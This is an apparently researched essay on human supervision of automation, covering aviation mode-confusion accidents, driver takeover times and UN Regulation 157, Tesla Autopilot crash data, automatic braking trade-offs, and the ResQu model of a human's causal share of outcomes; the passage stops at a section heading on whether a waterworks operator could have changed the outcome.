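The crew received messages that the autopilot was off and protections were lost, and one of the pilots read out the change to alternate law. They received no message that the airspeed readings disagreed, although the computers had detected this. The crew could have inferred the stall from the warning, the nose-high attitude and the rapid loss of height. According to the final report of the BEA, the French accident investigation agency, neither of the two co-pilots at the controls had practised flying by hand or handling unreliable airspeed at high altitude.

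### Were the cues good enough?

Many people in the industry instead fault the pilots for such accidents. Woods and Sarter quote one of them, La Burthe, who wrote in 1997 of "clear misuse of automation" in crashes of "trouble free aircraft". In their view, the machine worked as its designers intended and the displays showed what the crew needed, so the pilots should have responded properly.

Asiana 214 supports this reading best. The Safety Board's probable cause statement begins with the crew's mismanagement of the descent, and includes their inadequate monitoring of airspeed and their delay in abandoning the landing after they noticed the problem. Watching the airspeed on approach is a basic part of flying any aircraft. But even here, the Board's contributing factors included the complexity of the automation and how poorly the documentation and training explained it.

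In a nearly direct test of the Air Inter 148 case, Johnson and Pritchett had 12 airline pilots fly approaches in a simulator with a similar panel. On the fourth approach, an experimenter playing the co-pilot secretly engaged the vertical speed mode instead of the angle mode. One pilot caught it immediately, and another took over in time after losing about 1,500 feet. Six didn't act until they were about 500 feet above the ground, too late to be sure of avoiding it, and four never acted.

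The test was harder than real flying in some ways. None of the pilots had flown an A320 or used the transparent display before, and a real co-pilot might have helped. But all 12 commented on the high rate of descent. Some asked for speed brakes or a slightly shallower angle, and one attributed the rate to the mode he thought he was in. The pilots could tell from the cues that something was wrong, but only one worked out what it was, so the cues were not sufficient just because the crew could see the rate of descent.

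The official reports on the other two accidents criticise both the crew and the equipment. At Nagoya, the crew engaged an autopilot in a mode they did not want, and they had no direct warning of what it then did to the stabiliser. The BEA blamed inappropriate control inputs for the loss of control of Air France 447, and concluded that the crew never recognised the stall. Criticism of the crew is fair for the first 54 seconds of the stall warning, but weaker afterwards, because the warning fell silent in a deep stall and returned as the pilot began to respond correctly.

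In *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, Dekker (2019) traces the wider disagreement to two ideas of how people think. In the first, thinking happens in an individual mind and can be measured against how that mind should have worked. In the second, people and equipment build understanding together as events unfold. The reports on these accidents contain findings of both kinds, so an investigator who blames only the pilots or only the design has to leave some of them out.

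### What counts as a failure

In 2024, human factors researchers argued over what should count as an automation failure. Several held that automation can fail even when its software does what its designers specified. Software can respond correctly to false data, as on the Boeing 737 MAX, where it repeatedly pushed the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Others complained that descriptions such as "strong" and "silent" make good stories but are hard to test in experiments.

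Laboratory studies often make automation fail just by having it stop working, a method nobody in the exchange defended. When Kanaan and Donmez reviewed driving experiments, they found only two that used what the field calls systemic failures, such as automation that keeps operating outside the conditions it was designed for. Someone who reliably notices an autopilot switching off may still miss one that keeps flying in the wrong mode, so an assessment should include both kinds of failure.

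### Checks an assessor can run

The simplest check is to ask supervisors to predict what the machine will do. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* traces mode problems to three difficulties, which suggest three questions to put to a supervisor shortly before a mode change:

- Which mode is it in?
- What is it doing in that mode?
- What will it do next, and what will make it do that?

The assessor then lets the machine run and compares the answers with what happens. The same method works outside the cockpit. Suppose a driver has set adaptive cruise control to 110 kilometres an hour and is following a lorry at 80. The assessor can ask what the car will do when the lorry moves out of the lane. A driver who knows the system is on but does not expect the car to speed up has answered the first question correctly and the third incorrectly.

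Questions can draw a supervisor's attention to something they would have missed. This is a particular weakness of the common method of freezing a simulation, blanking the screens and asking the supervisor about the situation. Sarter and Woods preferred to include events in the flight that would draw a visible response from a pilot who was keeping track, and to ask pilots afterwards why they acted as they did. They thought asking people to rate their own awareness was of little use by itself, since someone who has misunderstood the situation may feel well informed.

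The assessor can also ask operators to explain surprising behaviour by the automation. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five events in which the automation had behaved unexpectedly. The share of complete and correct explanations ranged from 19 to 86 percent depending on the event. An average would hide the event that most pilots could not explain, so the assessor should report each event separately and start repairs with the one operators explain least well.

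The most demanding check is to put the automation into a wrong but plausible mode in a simulator without telling the supervisor, as Johnson and Pritchett did. The assessor should record when the supervisor first notices that something is wrong and when they identify the cause. A long gap suggests that the display makes the symptom visible but not its cause. The time to notice may be enough if the supervisor can respond safely without knowing the cause, for example by taking manual control and levelling off. It would not have been enough at Nagoya, because the crew had to know that the autopilot was opposing their inputs before they could stop it.

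Eye-tracking can help explain a poor result. Mumaw and Billman point out that the total time a pilot spends looking at an instrument does not show whether the pilot looked when it mattered, such as just after the autothrottle switched to HOLD and stopped managing the airspeed. A pilot who never looked may need a more noticeable signal. If the pilot looked but still expected the autothrottle to protect the speed, a louder alert would not help, and the pilot needs a clearer indication or better training.

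Assessors should test ordinary supervisors some time after training, and include rare situations as well as the standard procedures everyone practises. There is no agreed pass mark. If one person in twenty fails, they may need more training, but if most fail, as with the abandoned take-off, the organisation should change the display, the automation or the training course. Reminding people to watch the mode indications more carefully is easy, but Woods and Sarter judged that such reminders generally do not work when the situation is changing and the crew have other things to do.

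## Checking whether the operator can intervene in time

A supervisor who knows what the automation is doing may still be too late to stop it, as the crew at Bangalore were. An assessor therefore also has to compare the time available with the time an intervention takes.

### Adding up the seconds

The supervisor has control only if:

time available > time to notice + understand + decide + act + time for the action to take effect

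The time available starts with the first usable sign of trouble, such as an alarm or something visible through the windscreen. It ends when the harm would happen if nobody acted.

The driver whose car fails to slow for a broken-down van 150 metres ahead will reach it in 4.9 seconds at 110 kilometres an hour. Braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, she needs 67 metres to stop. Without braking, the car would cover that distance in 2.2 seconds, so she has 2.7 seconds before she must start to brake. The figures below for her reactions are invented.

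| Step | Watching the road | Reading a message |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the van | 0.7 s | 2.0 s |
| Understand that the car is not slowing | 0.5 s | 1.0 s |
| Decide to brake | 0.4 s | 0.5 s |
| Move a foot and press the pedal | 0.5 s | 0.7 s |
| Braking takes effect | 2.2 s | 2.2 s |
| **Total needed** | **4.3 s** | **6.4 s** |
| **Available** | **4.9 s** | **4.9 s** |

If she is watching the road, she stops about 20 metres short of the van, but if she is reading, she brakes and still hits it at about 90 kilometres an hour.

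Adding up the slowest time for each step overestimates how long an intervention takes, because the steps overlap and few people are slow at all of them. Timing the whole sequence and looking at the slower people gives a better estimate. Investigators can make the same calculation by working backwards from a vehicle's logs, as they could after the 2018 Uber crash.

### Why supervisors notice late

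People get worse at noticing rare events the longer they watch for them, which psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move around a clock face for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15 percent of the jumps in the first half-hour and about a quarter after that. Bainbridge drew on this research to argue that operators cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour if little is happening. An alarm can detect these events instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails.

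*Automation complacency* means checking a machine too little because it has usually worked. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people did two simulated cockpit tasks by hand while automation monitored the engines. After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. When watching the engines was their only task, people caught failures well in both conditions. Complacency may therefore come as much from competing work as from carelessness. Wickens and Kessel had earlier found that people detected failures better when they controlled a system by hand than when they monitored it.

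These laboratory signals were much smaller than a van in the road, so the figures do not apply directly to driving. Loss of practice also slows the later steps. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled the results of many driving experiments in a meta-analysis and found that people took over about a second faster the second time. That difference reflects familiarity gained within an experiment, so it is only weak evidence of how much people slow down after months without practice.

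### How long drivers take to respond

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They defined takeover time as the time from a takeover request, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The 520 results averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Almost all the studies used simulators, and five used a real car.

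The following differences come from comparisons within individual studies:

| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic present | +0.49 s |
| Hands-free visual task, such as reading a fixed screen | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |

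Only a few studies tested closed eyes or the effect of traffic. In this table, the handheld device has a larger effect than the visual task, perhaps because drivers have to put the device down before using the wheel.

The first row makes the average hard to interpret. People take over more slowly when they have more time, so a slow takeover may mean that the driver could not respond faster or saw no need to. The longest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so an assessor shouldn't treat it as the time people need, but shouldn't treat 2.72 seconds as a safe allowance either.

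In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied non-emergency takeovers, such as at a planned motorway exit. Their 26 drivers either monitored the system or read a newspaper until the car prompted them to take over. Drivers took longer when they had been reading, and their times varied more. Takeover times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, as quoted in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026). The researchers advised designers to consider this whole range instead of only the average, according to *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (University of Southampton, 2017).

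The slowest responses matter because collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times, as Martens and Zhang (2020) pointed out in *Transition from automated to manual driving*. Suppose a car gives every driver seven seconds to take over. If 95 drivers in 100 respond in three seconds and the other five need ten, the average of 3.35 seconds makes the design look generous, but five drivers don't have enough time.

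Practice still affects the results of newer experiments. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), each participant completed nine takeovers at 100 kilometres an hour in a simulator, with different amounts of traffic and different distracting tasks. Repeated takeovers are a good way to compare conditions, but by the ninth, the participant has had far more recent practice than a driver whose car has worked without trouble for months. An assessor who wants to know whether ordinary owners have enough time should give most weight to each participant's first takeover.

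### Touching the wheel and driving well

A driver can grab the wheel before working out what is wrong, so Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, measured takeover time to the first *conscious* input. The time to get hands and feet into position varies little between situations, possibly because it is closer to a reflex. Researchers usually count an input as conscious when the driver turns the wheel more than two degrees or presses the brake more than a tenth of the way. These thresholds are only a stand-in for conscious control, since a startled driver can easily turn the wheel that far.

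Their review of 100 articles divides the time a car should give the driver into takeover time and a buffer for what comes next. They calculated the buffer by subtracting takeover times from the time budgets that earlier experiments had recommended. On average, drivers took 2.65 seconds to take over, and the buffer was 6.00 seconds. An assessor who stops timing at the driver's first input may therefore leave out more than half of the time the driver needs.

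The recommended budgets ranged from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because the experiments differed in speed, traffic and what they counted as success. One experiment compared buffers of three to six seconds and found that four seconds was the shortest that met its target for collisions. A longer budget is not always better, because a driver who sees no reason for an early request may take it for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore favour cars that predict how long a particular driver will need, although such predictions are still under development.

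Real driving shows why the buffer matters. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 recordings of drivers taking over from driver-assistance systems, and examined 6,206 in which the driver kept following a vehicle or stayed in lane. In 2,031 of these, the car was still closing on the vehicle in front when the system disengaged. In 78.5 percent of those cases, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the danger peaked on average about 1.2 seconds after the switch to manual driving.

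A successful handover can come before the most dangerous moment. This doesn't mean that taking over made the situation worse, because a closing gap keeps closing until the brakes have slowed the car enough. These drivers also had an advantage over many simulator participants. Nobody had to prompt them, and in 65.6 percent of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, they started before the system disengaged. Many of the recordings came from volunteers using a particular add-on system, who may not be typical drivers.

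Some cars leave the driver almost no time to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) tested two real vehicles in situations where their steering systems reached their limits. On average, one issued a takeover request 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. A driver who waited for that request had no realistic chance of intervening in time, and only a driver who was already watching could have started earlier.

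### The ten seconds in UN Regulation 157

The international rules for automated lane keeping give the driver more time and do not depend on the driver responding. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that steer and control speed at up to 130 kilometres an hour on roads without pedestrians or cyclists. When such a system needs the driver to take over, it issues a *transition demand*. It must keep driving in the meantime and make the warning more insistent within four seconds.

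If the driver does not respond, the car performs a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, which normally brings it to a stop in its lane or somewhere safer. The manoeuvre may start no earlier than ten seconds after the demand. When the need for a demand can be anticipated, as with a motorway exit, the system must issue it early enough for the car to stop before that point. At 130 kilometres an hour, a car that holds its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at the normal limit of 4 metres per second squared needs about 520 metres to stop.

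Ten seconds is more than three times the average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis, though some of Eriksson and Stanton's drivers, who were not under time pressure, took longer. In many of the experiments, a driver who ran out of time would have hit a crashed car. Under the regulation, the automation stops the car when the ten seconds run out, so a slow driver holds up other traffic but is not the only protection against a collision.

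The guarantee is limited after a severe failure of the system or the vehicle, when the car may start its manoeuvre immediately and may no longer be able to meet all the regulation's requirements. The protection can also end early if the driver responds quickly. During a transition demand, the system may switch off once she is holding the wheel and appears attentive, which can mean only that she is looking mainly at the road. This shows that she is ready to steer, but not that she has understood why the car issued the demand. To ease the handover, the regulation requires the car to leave emergency braking available and permits temporary steering support.

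### Autopilot's last second

Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so the driver must watch the road throughout. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) examined 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact, when a driver who was only beginning to respond could have done almost nothing.

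But in the crashes with video, the scene would have been visible before the hand-back, for an average of eight seconds before impact. Detailed data from 11 of the crashes showed that no driver took evasive action between two and five seconds before impact. The short hand-back therefore does not prove that these drivers lacked time, though some may have, since eight seconds is an average.

NHTSA later published a breakdown of 109 crashes in which a Tesla had hit something in its path. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) estimated how long an engaged driver could have seen each hazard:

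| Hazard visible before impact | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

In the 59 crashes where the driver had at least five seconds, an attentive driver would usually have had time to intervene. Between two and five seconds, whether there was enough time depends on the speed, the road and whether the driver could steer around the hazard. When the driver had less than two seconds, NHTSA thought that prompt action might have made the crash less severe without preventing it. The table includes only crashes and not the occasions when a driver stepped in successfully, so it cannot show how often supervision fails.

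NHTSA also identified 55 crashes in which the driver appeared to have switched off the automatic steering by accident while the cruise control stayed on. Forty-three of them happened less than five seconds later. A driver who doesn't know she has taken over the steering can't begin to correct the car's course until she notices it drifting.

### Letting the machine act first

If the operator cannot be given enough time to intervene, a machine may be able to act without waiting. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, used probability to compare a computer that warns the driver with one that brakes by itself. In their scenario, the computer must detect that the vehicle in front is slowing sharply and that the driver has not braked.

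With a warning, the chance of preventing the accident is:

P(danger detected) × P(inaction detected) × P(driver responds properly to the warning)

With automatic braking, it is:

P(danger detected) × P(inaction detected)

The probability that a driver responds properly to a warning cannot be greater than one, so automatic braking is at least as good as warning, and better whenever some drivers would ignore the warning or respond too late. If the computer detects 95 percent of dangers and 98 percent of inactive drivers, and 70 percent of drivers respond properly to warnings, then warnings would prevent about 65 percent of the accidents and automatic braking about 93 percent.

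The multiplication assumes that the two kinds of detection fail independently, which would be false if one fault could disable both. The model also assumes that the warning or the brakes work once the computer triggers them, and that braking in time prevents the accident.

False alarms are the main complication. The computer can mistake a safe road for a dangerous one under either design. An unnecessary warning is usually only annoying, but unnecessary braking can lead to a rear-end collision. Inagaki and Sheridan recognised this but did not quantify it, and it can reverse the practical conclusion.

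If the computer makes a million checks while the driver is not braking, and 1,000 of those situations are dangerous, automatic braking prevents about 279 more accidents than warnings do at the detection rates above. If the computer mistakes one safe situation in 10,000 for a dangerous one, it also brakes needlessly about 98 times. If it mistakes one in 100, it brakes needlessly almost 9,800 times. The first system is probably worth having, but the second might cause more harm than it prevents, and drivers would soon want to switch it off.

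Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms, but the delay harms warnings more than automatic braking. After a warning, the driver still has to notice it, understand it, decide what to do and act, while the computer can apply the brakes directly.

If giving the human final authority means that a machine may never act without a person's approval, it rules out automatic emergency braking and allows accidents that drivers react too late to prevent. A weaker version of the rule would let the machine act but allow the driver to override it. This preserves most of the benefit when the driver is doing nothing, because no command from the driver conflicts with the machine's action.

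The case is harder when the driver does something the computer classifies as dangerous, such as moving into a lane where a faster car is approaching. Inagaki and Sheridan distinguished *hard protection*, which temporarily ignores the driver's steering, from *soft protection*, which stiffens the wheel but lets the driver push through. Hard protection prevents more accidents when the computer is right, but it also blocks proper lane changes when the computer is wrong. It is harder for a computer to infer that a driver intends to change lanes than to detect a foot on the brake.

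In earlier simulator experiments by Inagaki and others, drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection, which prevented them from changing lanes, even though the computer made no mistakes. People may be more willing to let a machine do what they failed to do than to let it stop them doing what they want. This supports letting the machine act first when a driver has not responded and little time is left, while letting the driver overrule it in less certain cases. Similarly, according to the introduction to UN Regulation 157, the driver can override the system at any time, but the detailed rules let the system delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre until the risk of collision has passed.

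### What driver monitoring can repair

Driver monitoring uses sensors to check whether a person is ready to intervene. It can shorten the time the driver takes to notice a problem, and perhaps the time to understand it. If it gets the driver in the table above to look up before the van appears, her total falls from 6.4 to 4.3 seconds and she stops in time. It doesn't change the distance to the van or the braking distance, and it may not save a driver whose car veers towards a barrier a metre away.

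The sensors also have to measure whether the driver is paying attention. In the 11 emergency-scene crashes with detailed data, every driver had hands on the wheel before impact. Nine of the cars had shown no alert about driver engagement until the last minute before impact, and four had shown none during the whole final period of Autopilot use. NHTSA concluded that drivers were meeting Tesla's monitoring criteria but still not paying enough attention. Tesla recalled the cars in December 2023 to address this. A camera that tracks the eyes measures attention more directly, but a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else.

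How quickly a system must detect that a driver is unavailable depends on the driver's role. UN Regulation 157 requires at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. If they are missing, the car warns the driver immediately, and issues a transition demand if the warning continues for 15 seconds. A driver who falls asleep could therefore go unnoticed for 30 seconds and receive the demand 15 seconds later. That delay can be acceptable if the car can drive and stop by itself, but a Level 2 car may need its driver within two seconds, and on a motorway it travels almost a kilometre in 30 seconds.

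An assessor should therefore test whether drivers who are already attentive can intervene in time. If they cannot, better monitoring will not help, and the designer must make the car warn earlier, travel more slowly or act by itself.

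## Calculating the human share of an outcome

A supervisor who understands the automation and has time to stop it may still rarely change the outcome. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) used information theory to measure such a person's *causal responsibility*, or actual influence on outcomes, on a scale from 0 to 1. They distinguish this from the duties that come with the job, which can stay the same while the influence disappears.

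Causal responsibility also requires more than control. A person who could change an outcome but never has reason to has a share of zero.

### Entropy and the formula

Suppose a machine recommends approving or refusing each loan application and a reviewer makes the final decision. *Entropy* measures how uncertain that decision is, in bits. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise when it happens, so an outcome with a probability of one half carries 1 bit and one with a probability of a quarter carries 2. Entropy is the average surprise:

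H(Z) = sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all possible outcomes

If approvals and refusals are equally common, the entropy is 1 bit. If 90 percent of decisions are approvals, the entropy falls to 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.47 bits, because you could usually guess the decision. If every decision is an approval, the entropy is zero.

*Conditional entropy* is the average uncertainty that remains once you know something else. The human share is then:

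share = H(Z | everything the automation contributes) / H(Z)

The automation's contribution consists of the data it collected, its analysis and the action it selected. The model has no other source of randomness, so any uncertainty about the outcome that remains once this contribution is known must come from the person. The human share is 0 when the automation's contribution completely determines the outcome and 1 when the outcome is statistically independent of that contribution.

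When the machine contributes only a recommendation Y, the numerator equals H(Z,Y) − H(Y), where H(Z,Y) is the joint entropy of the decision Z and the recommendation. Two later papers by the same two researchers misprint the subtracted term, so the version given here is the correct one to program.

### A reviewer who reverses at random

Suppose the machine recommends approval and refusal equally often, and the reviewer reverses a fixed share of its recommendations at random. The final decisions still split evenly, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Once you know the recommendation, the only remaining uncertainty is whether the reviewer reversed it.

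| Reversal rate | Uncertainty left, in bits | Human share |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 0.02 × 5.64 + 0.98 × 0.03 | 0.14 |
| 10% | 0.10 × 3.32 + 0.90 × 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 0.50 × 1 + 0.50 × 1 | 1 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the reviewer reverses every recommendation, which turns each outcome into its opposite. The human share is still zero because anyone who knows the recommendation can predict the decision.

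The bigger problem is that the share doesn't depend on whether the reversals were right. Suppose the machine gets 100 of 1,000 applications wrong, 50 of them approvals and 50 refusals. One reviewer reverses exactly those 100, so all 1,000 decisions are right. Another reverses 100 at random, which on average corrects 10 errors and introduces 90, leaving 820 decisions right, fewer than the 900 that would be right with no reviewer. Both reviewers have a share of 0.47. An assessor should therefore report the share alongside the number of errors before and after review.

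The share also doesn't reflect how much is at stake. A reviewer who reverses one recommendation in 1,000, and prevents a death each time, has a share of about 0.01. Two departments with the same reversal rate can also have very different shares, because the share depends on how varied the machine's recommendations are. If reviewers reverse 2 percent of recommendations at random, the share is 0.14 when the machine recommends approval in half of cases and 0.39 when it recommends approval in 95 percent. The share is higher in the second case because there was less uncertainty to begin with.

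The share may not measure the reviewer's own contribution at all. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) separates information available only from the human, only from the AI, and only from the two together. In the random example, knowing that the reviewer reversed a case doesn't help you predict whether the applicant got the loan unless you also know the recommendation. Under this decomposition, the whole 0.47 is available only from the two together, but ResQu attributes all of it to the reviewer.

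### When the machine is much better than the person

Douer and Meyer also calculated a theoretical human share for a reviewer who knows how good the machine is and makes the best possible use of it, rather than reversing its decisions at random. Their example was a weapon that classifies objects as targets, while an operator decides whether to fire. They described the weapon and the operator by their *sensitivity*, which is how well each can tell targets from other objects.

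A rational operator contributes less as the machine gets better. If the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, the operator's share falls below 20 percent, and if it is more than three times as sensitive, the share is close to zero. If the two are equally sensitive, the share is 40 to 60 percent when both are good and 60 to 80 percent when both are poor, because a poor machine adds little to the operator's judgement.

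The one exception is when the designers weighed errors differently from the operator, who should then rely on the machine less, however accurate it is. If the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator, the human share is under 10 percent when both use the same threshold for calling something a target, but 40 to 50 percent when their thresholds differ more than tenfold.

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) analyzes a real case at an Israeli cheese factory. When a sensor indicates that a milk tank is empty, the control-room operator starts an automatic wash. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors indicates that a full tank is empty, and the wash ruins the milk, at an average cost of 5,040 shekels. The operator can climb up and check the tank first, but if it is empty, the delay costs 750 shekels.

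More than 99.9 percent of the alerts are true. Operators thought their memory of whether a tank was empty would be right nine times out of ten, but even when an operator believes the tank is full after an alert, there is a 99.8 percent chance that it is empty. In that case, checking would cost about 748 shekels on average and washing about 11. The best policy is to wash at every alert, so the operator's share of the outcome is zero.

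The researchers then described an operator who followed this policy and ruined a full tank. The shift supervisor, the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker all held the operator fully responsible, or nearly so. In another scenario, the operator did climb up and found that the alert was correct. Three of the four still held the operator responsible for the delay. As in Woods's double bind, the operator was blamed both for following the machine and for doubting it.

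The researchers call these answers anecdotal, since they asked only one person in each role. In the first scenario, the critics said the operator should have called the supervisor, who had filled the tank half an hour earlier. The objection is reasonable, because the theoretical share depends on which options the calculation includes, and this one includes only washing and climbing. If a call costs less than 11 shekels' worth of time, an operator who is in doubt should make it, and the share is no longer zero.

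An operator with a share near zero still has the same formal duty. Douer and Meyer therefore think that requiring a human in the loop can be futile and may expose that human to unjustified liability. In their model, it makes no difference whether the weapon waits for approval or fires unless the operator objects, because the information is the same. But the model leaves out time, which matters if the operator has only two seconds to object. A designer can raise the share without making the machine worse only by giving the person information the machine lacks.

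### What people did and felt

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019), students at Tel Aviv University acted as factory inspectors. They judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, while a red or green light showed a machine's classification. Forty percent of the items were defective, and participants lost twice as many points for accepting a defective item as for rejecting a good one. The researchers counted only the last 50 of the 100 trials with each machine, so that participants had time to learn.

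The first experiment had 60 participants. The researchers gave half of them a harder version of the task, in which a person working alone could expect to get about 69 percent right, compared with 87 percent for the others. Everyone worked with a weak machine and a strong one, whose accuracy matched these two levels. The second experiment gave 30 participants the harder task and two strong machines. One was set to the same priorities as the participants, while the other was set so cautiously that it flagged nearly every defective item and 65 percent of the good ones.

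| Experiment | Person | Machine | Theoretical share | Measured share | Felt contribution (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 1 | Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 1 | Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 1 | Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| 2 | Weak | Strong, same priorities | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| 2 | Weak | Strong, overcautious | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The theory predicted the order of the conditions well, with a correlation of 0.98 between the theoretical and average measured shares. But its predictions were far off for weak participants with a strong machine, who contributed more than three times as much as they should have in both experiments. These participants overrated their own ability. Together with the machine, they were worse at telling good items from defective ones than the machine was alone, so they would have done better to follow its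 light every time.

Participants' sense of their own contribution also followed the measured share closely, although it depended most on how good they thought the machine was. They had an advantage over most supervisors because the screen showed them after every trial whether they had been right. The cheese factory paper cites these experiments as evidence that people hold others more responsible than themselves, but in the final version of the experiments paper, the two ratings were similar.

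A newer experiment suggests that people can feel responsible without having any control. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone while an AI system greyed out some of the six actions. In the last situation, every action led to a crash, so no participant could have prevented it. People left with a single action felt less responsible for the crash than people with two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ.

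### What an assessor needs

To calculate a measured share, an assessor needs a log that pairs the machine's contribution with the final outcome over many cases. Fifty cases are too few when reversals are rare. In the loan example, one reversal in 50 gives a share of 0.14 and two give 0.24, a difference of 0.10 from a single decision. Conditions must also be stable over the period the log covers. If the reviewer was still learning, or grew tired towards the end, the average does not accurately describe either phase.

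The log should include more than the machine's recommendations. Suppose the machine also displays a confidence score, and the reviewer reverses every recommendation that scores below 60 percent and accepts the rest. An assessor who looked only at the recommendations would credit her with a large share of the outcome. Once the assessor includes the confidence scores, her share is zero, because the machine's output determines every decision.

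A theoretical share needs different data: how common each kind of case is, how often the machine errs in each direction, how well the person does alone, and how serious each kind of error is. Since these are often estimates, the assessor should recalculate with higher and lower values. The worked applications assume that the person and the machine look at unrelated evidence, which is unlikely if both read the same loan file. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models this overlap and finds that people who don't allow for it count the shared evidence twice. With moderate overlap and a weak AI, these people would decide better without the AI's advice.

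Accounting for fatigue and other changes over time requires a different model. Saad and Meyer (2023) developed one in *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*. They warned of a "Responsibility Cliff" because the person's causal responsibility is sensitive to a drop in their ability to detect problems.

### Single events

An average share is almost no guide to a single decision. A reviewer with a share of 0.02 over a year may have been the sole cause of the one refusal that ended up in court. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposes two measures for single events. One estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the person, and the other estimates how reasonable the decision was given what the person knew.

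In one example, an alarm system reports a problem, and the alarm alone puts the chance of a real problem at 72 percent. The person has seen something that on its own would put the chance at 1 percent. Together, the two pieces of evidence put it at 8 percent. The person ignores the alarm, and the problem turns out to be real. About 79 percent of the information came from the person, but the decision gets the top score for reasonableness because ignoring the alarm had by far the better expected result.

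The reasonableness score compares the exponentials of the expected payoffs, so it depends on the units used for the payoffs. In this example, accepting the alarm scores almost zero, but it scores 85 percent if the investigator divides all the payoffs by 100. The ranking of the options stays the same, so investigators can rely on the ranking more safely than on the score.

George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues at Delft University of Technology (2025) took another approach to single events, for people and vehicles sharing space. In *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, they measure what share of someone's collision-free moves another party takes away, compared with what that party was expected to do. If a robot's sudden turn leaves a pedestrian with four safe moves instead of ten, the robot scores 0.6. The method doesn't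 require a long record, but someone has to decide what the robot was expected to do.

The measure fails when two parties block the same moves, because removing only one of them would not free those moves, so both score zero. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (George, Guenov and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a score for the group. The same problem could arise whenever two safeguards fail together and each party points out that the other's failure alone would have caused the outcome.

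### Why the share is not blame or liability

A reviewer who reads every file and rightly agrees with the machine each time has a share of zero, and so does one who approves every recommendation without reading the files. Only the second has neglected her duty. To judge them, an investigator has to ask what each could have known and done, which the formula leaves out.

The ResQu calculation also leaves out everyone except the person and the machine. If the reviewer's share is 0.14, some of the other 0.86 may reflect the employer's decision to allow 30 seconds per file, or the choice of data that trained the machine, so 0.86 is not the manufacturer's share. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) criticises other methods of attribution for putting too much blame on whoever contributes most to an outcome. Anyone who reads a ResQu share as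 a share of fault would make the same mistake.

Douer and Meyer suggest that their measures could help courts divide damages between several parties. The measures could help show that a supervisor had little influence. But a court that charged the reviewer 14 percent of the damages because her share was 0.14 would be charging her for reversing the machine, even if every reversal was right.

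## Deciding whether a supervisor of automation can fairly be blamed

To judge whether a supervisor deserves blame, an investigator has to find out what she could have done and what she knew. Philosophers usually set two conditions for moral responsibility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). The *control condition* is that the person had enough control over what happened. The *knowledge condition* is that she was aware enough of what she was doing and what might follow.

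Suppose a woman works alone at a waterworks from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., monitoring software that adds chlorine to a town's drinking water. At 3:50 a.m., the software starts adding far too much, and a figure on her screen silently turns from green to amber. She has 12 minutes to press a stop button before the water flows to the town. She doesn't press it, and 40 people fall ill. Whether she deserves blame depends on facts not given here.

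### Could she have changed the outcome?

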